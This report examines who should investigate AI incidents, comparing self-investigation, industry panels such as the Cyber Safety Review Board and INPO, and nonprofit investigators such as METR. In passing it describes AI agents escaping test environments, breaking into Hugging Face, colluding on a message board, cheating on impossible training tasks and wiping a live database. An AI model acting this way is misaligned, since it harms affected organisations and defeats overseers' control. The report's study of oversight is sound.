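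Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine Cruise's conduct. The firm reviewed more than 200,000 documents, interviewed 88 people and published its report in January 2024. It found that over 100 employees, including senior leaders, had known about the dragging before the meeting with the Department of Motor Vehicles. They had planned to show the video without describing the dragging, and a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. The lawyers blamed bad leadership, poor judgment and a hostile attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish a deliberate attempt to deceive.

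| Date | Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspension of its driverless permits, partly for misrepresenting safety information |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty for withholding information |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine, after Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation |

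The admission in the last row is hard to reconcile with the law firm's most lenient conclusion. Even so, Quinn Emanuel harshly criticized the clients paying it, and its report remains the main source for what Cruise's employees knew and when.

Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on it. Losing the permits did the company much more harm. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

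This case supports both sides. Cruise's engineers found the fault quickly and, within about five weeks, recalled 950 cars to change the software, as defenders of self-investigation would expect. The failure came when other people in the company decided what to tell the regulators. The regulators discovered the omission because the crash happened on a public street, with a victim and emergency crews, and because a second agency had seen the full video. When an AI agent misbehaves inside its developer's own network, there may be no witnesses outside the company, so a developer that omitted something would be less likely to be caught than Cruise was.

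### Can employees investigate freely?

An internal inquiry depends on employees willing to report bad news and executives willing to listen. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the White House signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models first attacked other organisations. Two days later, news broke that the company had fired three members of its safety staff.

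Two of the three researchers OpenAI parted ways with, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes. In its first statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, "breaking the trust essential to our work".

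Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They deny leaking to the press and say they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was making up its internal policies as it went along. By their account, Korbak tried to follow those policies as they stood at the time. They say Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with people at other companies, as part of joint work on ensuring that models can still be monitored. They also say Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, they say, she told the executive within minutes.

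Korbak said separately that OpenAI had told him, orally but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, with several clear violations, and it did not link the firings to METR or the hack. On 9 October the company repeated its charge of a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it gave no further details (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

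Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI may hold evidence that it cannot publish without exposing more confidential information or harming its former employees, and the three researchers have an obvious interest in making their conduct look good. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that nobody had enforced before. The dismissals came about five weeks after METR's report, so they can't have changed its findings.

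The firings could still affect the next inquiry. An outside investigator relies on employees to interpret logs and to mention records the investigator doesn't know about. An employee who thinks a colleague was just fired for crossing an unclear boundary is safest answering only the questions asked. Korbak and colleagues write that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is", and they ask the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. That request is reasonable whichever account of the firings is correct. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, though METR was among the four outside assessors that signed agreements with the company on 16 November.

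The law only partially protects such employees. California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for critical safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act. It does not list outside nonprofits, even those the company has invited in. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers and to keep the pause on models in place until independent oversight exists.

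### Why companies write less down

A company can distort its own investigation without punishing anyone, by not recording what its staff conclude. American law gives it reasons to do so. If an engineer writes that managers knew about a danger and carried on, an injured person's lawyer can use that sentence as evidence of negligence.

Attorney-client privilege offers a way around the problem by letting a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court if they were made to get legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover conversations between a company's lawyers and its ordinary employees. A related rule protects documents prepared in expectation of a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, so a court can still order a company to produce its activity logs. But the analysis of those logs may stay secret,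 and companies often have their lawyers hire the technical experts to make that more likely. OpenAI's use of CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers fits this pattern, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI had anything to hide.

Companies can't be sure that legal privilege will protect an investigator's findings, which discourages them from putting those findings in writing. After a large data breach at the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers suing it, reasoning that the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods studied the effects of such rulings in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), drawing on interviews with lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators. They found that lawyers often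 told investigators to leave out recommendations for better security, and increasingly told them not to write a final report at all. As a result, the people repairing the system could know less about the breach than the lawyers did.

Breaches of this kind are similar enough to AI incidents that the same habits will probably spread to them. The admissions in OpenAI's August report are some evidence against this, but they concerned an attack the whole industry already knew about. The pressure to write little is probably stronger when the incident is still private.

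Defenders of self-investigation answer that legislators could remove much of this pressure with safe-harbour rules, which shield a company from some penalties or lawsuits if it investigates and reports honestly. American aviation has had such rules since the 1970s. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the report. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. In medicine, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send analyses of errors to specialist organisations and keeps those analyses out of most lawsuits, though courts can still obtain the patient's medical record.

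A safe harbour may deny people harmed in an incident the clearest explanation of what happened to them. A broad one would also reward a company for reporting a danger it had knowingly ignored. A sensible compromise for AI, based on the medical rule, would protect a developer's analysis but leave the logs open to regulators and courts, and would withdraw the protection if the developer left out an important fact. Under this rule, a Cruise engineer could have written freely about why the car misread the collision, and the company would still have faced penalties for the reports that failed to mention the dragging.

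## The case for panels staffed by industry experts

On an industry panel, engineers from one AI developer would help judge what went wrong at another. This is meant to keep the expertise of a self-investigation without leaving the verdict to the company's own managers. The United States has tried such panels in two other fields. The government dismissed the members of its computer security panel after three years, but the nuclear industry's panel has inspected reactors since the early 1980s.

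### What peers know

Few people have trained a frontier model or run thousands of agents at once, and most of them work for a handful of companies. An outsider can learn to read the logs, but judging the decisions of a developer's staff is harder because it requires knowing what competent staff elsewhere would have done. An engineer who has answered security alerts at another developer would know how often such alerts are false and how disruptive it is to stop a run, and could therefore judge whether OpenAI's on-call staff were reasonable to let the ExploitGym run continue in June.

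A panel also sees more failures than any one company does. AIChE/CCPS's *Recommendations for Establishing Process Safety Investigation Boards* (2014), a paper from the chemical engineering profession, argues that companies are likely to be poorly equipped to investigate their own catastrophes because these are so rare. It adds that the lessons often stay at the site where the accident happened. AI incidents are much more common than refinery explosions, but their lessons can also stay inside one company. A developer that heard about the agents' message board at OpenAI could check its own systems that day.

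Peers may also have a motive to be strict, because one company's failure can lead to public anger or new laws that hurt the whole industry, including careful companies. This is the weakest part of the case, since a company can also gain customers when a rival fails.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In May 2021 President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), after Russian hackers entered federal agencies through software from SolarWinds. The board began work in February 2022 inside the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Its 15 original members were senior officials and private experts, including employees of Google, Microsoft, Verizon and the security firm Palo Alto Networks. DHS chose the private members, who served part-time and kept their jobs.

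Robert Silvers, the DHS official who chaired the board, explained its conflict-of-interest rules to Lawfare. Private members served in a personal capacity and could not share what they learned with their employers. They had to disclose every asset, stock and source of income to DHS. Members with a conflict could also recuse themselves. They could sit out just the parts of a review where the conflict arose, according to the *CSRB FAQs* (2024) from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency that supported the board.

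Outsiders could do little to check how well this worked. Representative Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, complained that neither Congress nor the public could see how DHS selected industry members or decided on recusals. In MeriTalk's *Rep. Garbarino Wants More Transparent Cyber Safety Review Board*, he warned that companies might not volunteer information to a board of their competitors. Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security compliance company, supported the board but told the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January 2024 that anyone who could profit from an investigation of a competitor must face a recusal process. She called this "a bare minimum" (The Washington Times, 2024).

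The board had no subpoena power, so it could not compel people to testify or hand over records. It sent written requests for information and held interviews. In 2023 the Biden administration sent Congress a draft law, DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), to give the board a permanent legal basis, and also pressed for subpoena power. Garbarino opposed granting that power while concerns about conflicts of interest remained. His objection was reasonable because a power to demand a company's records is more dangerous when people who work for its competitors hold it. Congress could have met the objection by giving the power to full-time government staff, who could remove trade secrets before industry members saw the evidence. Hamin (2024), in *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board*, proposed combining some full-time members with part-time experts from industry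 and government, which would have made this easier.

### What the board found at Microsoft

The board's third review is the best evidence for using industry experts. It covered a 2023 attack in which hackers linked to the Chinese government stole a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge proof that they had logged in. They used it to read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations.

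In April 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft Exchange Online was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It based much of its reasoning on how other companies did the same job. Microsoft had stopped replacing its old consumer signing keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused an outage, so a key made in 2016 still worked in 2023. The board found that Google, Amazon and Oracle had safeguards Microsoft lacked. An investigator who didn't know this might have accepted that replacing keys was too risky.

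The board also got Microsoft to correct its public account. The company had said the key probably escaped in a crash dump, a file a computer saves when a program fails. It had found no crash dump containing the key, but it changed the statement only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Neither the board nor Microsoft established how the hackers got the key.

That June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. His statement is some evidence that the verdict was fair, although Microsoft sells so much software to the government that it had good reason not to argue. The same commercial pressure probably explains why the board could do its work without subpoenas. A company with fewer federal contracts, or more to hide, could have refused to answer.

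Dmitri Alperovitch, who ran a think tank, served as acting deputy chair for this review in place of Heather Adkins, who worked for Google, Microsoft's competitor in cloud computing and office software. Despite that precaution, Google used the board's findings to its advantage, citing them within two months in an offer aimed at Microsoft's customers. Nothing suggests that Google influenced the findings, but the episode shows why a company might hesitate to open its records to a board that includes its competitors' employees.

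### The incident it did not review

Biden ordered the board to begin with the SolarWinds hack. The board instead reviewed a flaw in Log4j, free software that programs worldwide relied on, and then Lapsus$, a loose group of young hackers who extorted large companies. Neither review required it to judge a powerful American company.

ProPublica reported in July 2024 that a full SolarWinds review would have drawn attention to Microsoft years earlier. The Russian hackers had exploited a weakness in a Microsoft product, and a former employee said he had warned the company about it. DHS said others had already studied the hack closely. A Microsoft lawyer sat on the original board, but there is no public evidence that she affected the decision not to conduct a full review. The government also had reason to avoid the subject, because federal agencies had failed to notice the intruders for months.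 In Senate testimony, Herr (2024) therefore wanted a board free of conflicts of interest from government as well as industry.

Recusal rules apply only once a review has started, so they don't help when a panel never opens one. A panel for AI incidents would need published criteria for choosing which incidents to review, or an outside body that could order it to take a case.

The board ended abruptly in January 2025, when the new Trump administration dismissed the members of all DHS advisory committees. At the time it was studying Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had hacked American telephone companies. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Federal Cyber Safety Review Board Sacked* (2025) reported that the board had by then won significant trust in the private sector. The experts had shown they could do the work, but the board existed only by presidential order, so a new administration could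 empty it without asking Congress.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and before the end of the year the electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund and oversee. INPO has criticised its members harshly, which a body run by its own industry would normally be unlikely to do.

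About every two years, INPO sends a team of roughly 20 people, some its own staff and others on loan from other operators, to each plant for around two weeks. They watch the crews work, interview managers and grade the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO does not publish the grades, but its head reads them out at a closed annual meeting of the companies' chief executives, so an executive with a bad plant is identified in front of the people whose businesses it endangers. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes Michael Morris, chairman of a company that owned a nuclear plant, calling chief executives' involvement "the key to the success of INPO".

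American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after the accident and produced more than 90% of their possible output in the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal. INPO doesn't account for all of this improvement, because the government regulator also tightened its rules and better operators bought weak plants. Output is also an imperfect measure of safety, although a plant that keeps breaking down is unlikely to be safe.

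### Why the operators felt bound to one another

According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, nuclear companies committed to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because they recognised that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

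The commentator Jack Devanney thinks insurance mattered more. Under the Price-Anderson Act, when damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, every reactor operator in the country must help pay. Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and says the companies created INPO once they understood it. That is doubtful, because in 1979 an operator owed at most $5 million per reactor for an accident elsewhere, much less than it would have lost if the government had closed its plant. Congress raised the limit to $63 million in 1988, so the law probably did more to sustain INPO than to create it.

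Insurance has a more direct effect on operators. Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured. The operators' mutual insurer also considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so a bad grade costs money even though the public never sees it.

Shame and insurance premiums did not always make plants improve. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the regulator closed the plant because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board, blaming the company's leadership, and the top two executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on the regulator behind it. Claims Journal's explanation, that INPO works without federal authority, omits the regulator's role.

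Peers can also miss a serious fault. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had built up for years, and both INPO's teams and the government's inspectors had missed it on their visits.

INPO's secrecy makes it a poor model for telling the public what happened. Managers speak more freely when their words won't be published, and the regulator can read the reports. But a group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader spent years suing for the regulator's copies, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could withhold them. Members of Congress also worried about INPO's relationship with the regulator, and in 1990 Representatives Peter Kostmayer and Edward Markey requested the review that became GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute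 of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). Markey, now a senator, sponsors a 2026 bill on AI investigations.

### Do AI developers meet the same conditions?

AI developers meet few of the conditions that made INPO effective.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between members | Little in 1979, when most had a local monopoly | Intense, for customers, staff and investors |
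| Effect of another member's accident | A share of the bill, and possible closure of every plant | Possible new laws, but also new customers |
| Penalty for ignoring the panel | Higher premiums, with a regulator that can close the plant | No shared insurer and no federal operating licence to lose |
| Number of peers | Dozens of companies with similar reactors | A handful at the frontier |

A nuclear operator in Ohio lost nothing by teaching one in Georgia how to train its crews, because they sold electricity to different customers and did not compete. AI developers do compete, and one that explained how it stops agents from escaping might reveal to rivals how it trains them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research and practices, but sharing research is a much lighter commitment for a developer than letting a rival's engineers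 watch its staff for two weeks and grade them.

Governments and insurers could create some of the missing conditions. If federal agencies bought AI systems only from developers that accepted peer inspection, developers that refused would lose those sales. Insurers could require inspection before covering businesses that use AI agents. Both steps would give developers some reason to act on a panel's criticism, though neither would give them a shared fate like the reactor operators'.

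### Judging a rival

A panel of competitors has a conflict of interest that ordinary outside investigators don't. Its members may gain by being too harsh on a rival or too lenient about a practice they all share.

The best-known American example of the first danger involved a safety device for boilers. In 1971 a firm called McDonnell & Miller dominated the market, and one of its executives was vice-chairman of a committee that interpreted the safety code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. A small competitor, Hydrolevel, had begun to win customers with a device that worked after a short delay. McDonnell & Miller arranged for someone to ask the society about such delays. The committee's chairman sent a reply suggesting that they were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. In 1982, after Hydrolevel had gone out of business, the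 Supreme Court held the society itself liable under antitrust law.

Excessive leniency is harder to detect because nobody on the panel has a reason to object. After the July hack, Anthropic warned that its own models had also escaped from test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations. An Anthropic engineer deciding whether OpenAI's testing was reckless would partly be judging their own employer. If every developer isolates its test agents poorly, a panel of developers may correctly conclude that OpenAI followed normal industry practice, even though that practice failed to protect Hugging Face.

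Recusal works badly in an industry this small. Suppose each of the six companies that signed the White House accord supplied one expert to a panel investigating OpenAI. If the experts from OpenAI and its direct rivals stepped aside, only Nvidia's would remain, and Nvidia sells chips to the others. The CSRB avoided this problem by taking many of its private members from security firms and think tanks. An AI panel could do the same and add engineers from banks or hospitals that run agents, though these experts would know more about how an agent broke in than about how its training led it to try.

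Companies could also lend experts to a public body. India's Oil Industry Safety Directorate, which analyses accidents in the oil and gas industries, has a small core of technical staff on loan from the industry, according to AIChE/CCPS. An expert on loan answers to the government but expects to return to a company, and may be reluctant to embarrass it. A stricter arrangement would let rivals' engineers answer technical questions without voting on the findings, much as manufacturers help official air crash inquiries.

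Antitrust law allows competitors to investigate an accident together on such a panel, but they risk breaking it if they use the meetings to share prices or release dates, or agree to keep a product off the market. A warning that a certain kind of agent is unsafe could look like such an agreement if every large developer endorsed it and a smaller firm's business depended on that kind of agent. The panel would face less legal risk if government staff set the agenda and held the confidential records, and if each company decided separately how to respond to the panel's recommendations.

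### The proposals in Congress

Markey's bill, introduced in September 2026, would exclude the companies from judging incidents. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, describes a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would choose its five members, subject to the Senate's approval, and each would serve for five years. No more than three could belong to the same party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It would not assign legal fault, which should make witnesses more candid.

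The board would examine attacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses. That scope may be too narrow. For example, it would probably exclude the breach of an Australian government website by OpenAI's agents, even though OpenAI is an American company.

Other lawmakers want to involve developers more closely. Twenty-six members of the House, seven of them Republicans, launched a caucus on AI safety on 19 November. After a security incident, they want to bring together developers, independent experts and officials to brief lawmakers and help find solutions, according to Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. Such a meeting could spread a warning quickly, but it would be a weak way to establish the facts because the developer would be presenting its own evidence.

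A bipartisan bill from that same week would create a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board amid series of tech outages*). The board's value will depend heavily on whether company employees may vote on its findings. If they may, the law should require the board to publish each recusal and keep company employees from seeing competitors' raw records. If only officials may vote, those conflicts of interest largely disappear, but the board will need enough money to compete with AI developers for staff.

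## The case for academic and nonprofit investigators

University and nonprofit researchers could bring much of an industry panel's expertise to an investigation without letting one developer judge another. They have no product to protect. They also routinely publish their work, usually in enough detail for others to repeat it and correct a mistaken finding, even if the company never reopens the case.

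Researchers have an incentive to exaggerate, since an alarming result about rogue AI attracts more readers and donors than a dull one, but their colleagues act as a check. A model that switches off a safety control may be resisting its developer or may have misread its instructions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that closer study of such behaviour, which it calls "model forensics", has largely found benign explanations.

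Researchers can also be blunt with the companies that give them access. In a review published in May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. Three months later Anthropic gave METR access again for a much longer assessment, so evaluators do not always lose access after a harsh review.

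### What METR asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its agents' part in the Hugging Face hack, METR proposed independent investigations into the causes of AI misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would log all such incidents and investigate the worst more deeply. Independent researchers would lead these deeper investigations or at least review them in depth. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

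Investigators would first establish which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning changed, whether it deceived people or colluded with other agents, and whether it would have behaved worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause of this behavior in training and check whether the developer's planned fix addressed that cause. METR listed four kinds of access investigators would need. Its team got about half of them during six days at OpenAI over the next three weeks.

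| Access | What investigators could learn | Did OpenAI grant it? |
|---|---|---|
| Running the models | Whether the behaviour recurs when the task or instructions change | Not for the unreleased model |
| Full transcripts | What each agent did, and what it wrote before acting | Mostly, by the third visit |
| Staff interviews | What employees noticed and which other records exist | Yes, with nine employees |
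| Searches of training data | How often similar behaviour occurred during training | No, training was out of scope |

The training data matters most for preventing another incident. If a model repeatedly earned high scores in training by cheating on impossible tasks, repairing the network it escaped from would leave that habit in place. Investigators could have another AI model search the training records for similar episodes and count them. For stronger evidence, METR suggests ablation tests, in which someone removes part of the training data, retrains the model, and checks whether it still misbehaves. Retraining a frontier model would be very expensive, so investigators would probably have to use a smaller one, and the result might not carry over.

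METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and suggests narrower inquiries to establish basic facts sooner. Giving investigators wider access increases the risk of leaks. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Investigators can reduce this risk by working at the developer's offices, but the developer then controls the computers they use.

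### What outsiders can do without permission

ROGUE-AI, a November 2026 study by Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University, collected AI incidents without asking any company for records. Its AI agents ran six rounds of web searches for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Screening and merging duplicates left 253 incidents, and the agent that checked them against their sources corrected 76.

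The researchers then tested whether the cause named in a report could produce the harm. They built 108 replications of 96 incidents, at an average cost of $3.28 each. The Replit deletion shows how these work. Reports blamed a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site. The researchers built an offline copy of this arrangement, in which running the software's tests wipes 1,206 live records. They also built a matched control, identical except that the tests use a temporary database. They gave agents the same task in both versions and estimated

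τ = Pr(harm with the hazard) − Pr(harm without the hazard).

If a model's τ is above zero, the hazard makes harm more likely when that model does the task. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions, which is good evidence that sharing the database was dangerous.

Across all the replications, agents running on five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of the controls. Wang and colleagues say they reproduced the reported harm in 89% of the replications, but the main runs reproduced it in only 57 of 108, or 53%. For the other 51, the researchers tried older or weaker models and modified some of the replications, for example by giving agents more turns or restoring a product detail, and reproduced another 39. The 89% therefore measures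 how many of the reported failures some model could commit, and the 53% is the better guide to whether today's agents would repeat them.

Repeated attempts make success more likely, so the researchers limited what they could change. They could remove something the report did not mention, restore something it did, or allow more turns, and they had to change the control in the same way. These rules prevent the crudest cheating, but the results still depend on who builds the test. When a different AI model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the originals, the two versions gave different results for five of them on whether the incident happened again.

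The team also replicated the start of the Hugging Face incident. They put 70 agents in separate containers and gave half of them a task they could not finish because another agent held the key they needed. A configuration file listed a message board that nobody had told the agents to use. Eleven of the 35 agents without a key posted requests on it. When the file instead listed a read-only copy of a software store, none of the 70 posted, although the board was still running. The experiment shows that agents need little prompting to start asking one another for help. It could not reproduce the break-in, which depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems, and it could not have revealed that most of the attackers were interested in the scoring program, which was learned from OpenAI's transcripts.

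A successful replication shows that a cause can produce a harm, but not that it did so in the reported incident. The researchers could have built a convincing test in which an agent deletes a season of Swedish television, even though TV4 blamed human error for the real loss. Most reports also omit which model was running, so researchers may learn little about the original model by testing current ones.

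A failed replication is even less conclusive. The researchers never reproduced the harm in twelve of the 108 cases, and in seven of those twelve, the reports described the destructive command but little of what led up to it. The harm may have depended on an earlier conversation they could only guess at.

### Independence by permission

Investigators need the company's records to answer the questions that replication leaves open, and the company can set conditions for seeing them. A study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election shows how such conditions can shape research even when nobody censors it.

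Facebook, now Meta, invited Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University to lead the project, and they recruited 15 more academics. Meta covered the project's costs but did not pay the academics. The academics had the final say over the papers' content, and Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds. They also registered their plans in advance, which made it hard for either side to hide an unwelcome result.

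The first four papers appeared in July 2023. In one experiment, the researchers replaced some consenting users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months. Those users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, served as the project's independent observer. In *Science* in 2023, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model. Meta's employees handled the raw data, and the academics depended on them to explain what it contained, since outsiders can't request records they don't know exist. Meta could also limit which subjects the project studied, and so influence the conclusions without editing the papers.

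Outside investigators can also be misled when a company changes the system they are studying. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had taken emergency measures against election misinformation while the feed experiment was running. The ordinary feed was therefore unusually cautious for part of the study, and the comparison may have made Meta's algorithm look better than it normally was. The original researchers defended their work. Even if Meta had good reasons for the measures, they could still have altered the experiment. Similarly, if an AI developer improves a model's safeguards after an incident and doesn't keep the old version, investigators may end up testing a safer system than the one that failed.

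### What Anthropic let METR publish

In autumn 2026, METR assessed the pace of Anthropic's research on terms that resembled those of an invited incident investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, including figures on computing power and headcount. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it.

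Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

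Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because details of how a leading developer speeds up its research would help its rivals. But readers cannot tell whether each redaction was necessary. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have reached a different estimate from the same material. Without that material, other teams cannot check the work, and the ability to do so is one of the main advantages of using researchers.

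Even so, the public learned something from METR's access that it could not have learned otherwise. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version that METR was able to read. The central estimate in that version was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said a speed-up above two was plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

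Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, had argued in a personal capacity in September that talk of "verifying" AI safety was premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) pointed out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can sign off a company's books without publishing every invoice, because readers know which rules the accountant applied. AI evaluators have no such rules, so readers need to see more of the evidence. If a developer has a good reason to keep evidence secret, it could let a second team examine that evidence in confidence and publish whether they agree with the first.

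### New laws on independent verifiers

Several American states want to make outside assessment less dependent on invitations. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems or developers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) summarises the laws that states passed this year, including three from California, Connecticut and Illinois.

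| Law | What it does | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 (September) | Lets a state agency designate IVOs that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods | Developers need not hire one |
| Connecticut, HB 5222 (May) | Lets the state choose IVOs to assess AI systems against its risk standards | A pilot, with at most five IVOs |
| Illinois, SB 315 (July) | Requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers' assessments of catastrophic risk | Audits begin in 2028 |

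These laws, like the external audits in the White House accord, concern routine assessment more than incidents. Kalkar and colleagues argue that an IVO's findings should apply only to the version and setting it tested. By that rule, even an excellent audit of a public model would have revealed little about the unreleased model OpenAI was testing in July with its safeguards off.

The laws could still help after an incident. A state that had already checked an organisation's competence and independence could call on that organisation quickly, provided that legislators also gave the organisation access to the developer's records. Auditors could make sure that those records exist. In *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues proposed that audited systems keep a detailed trail of their operations, like an aircraft's flight recorder. A yearly check that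 the system is keeping this trail may be more useful to an investigator than a certificate that the system is safe.

A draft bill in Congress from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would go further by making verification mandatory for the most powerful models, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article in favour of the bill. IVOs would monitor risk continuously and report to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least twice a year. A verifier already monitoring a developer when an agent escapes would have a head start on any investigator who arrives later, but it might also have to explain why it missed the danger.

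### A small circle

The laws assume there are enough independent experts. The Washington Examiner article credits the strongest independent work to "a few small outfits", naming METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and all five have given it access and tokens. In August it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. This makes it easier for METR to refuse developers' money, and pooled funding could do the same for other evaluators. But even a rich nonprofit needs a company's permission to see its logs.

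Evaluators and developers' safety staff also know one another. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. She and Ryan Greenblatt co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper on overseeing AI models by reading their written reasoning, with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its lead authors were Tomek Korbak, then at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni, then at Apollo Research. A year later both were at OpenAI, where Korbak was METR's technical contact when Greenblatt came to investigate the hack.

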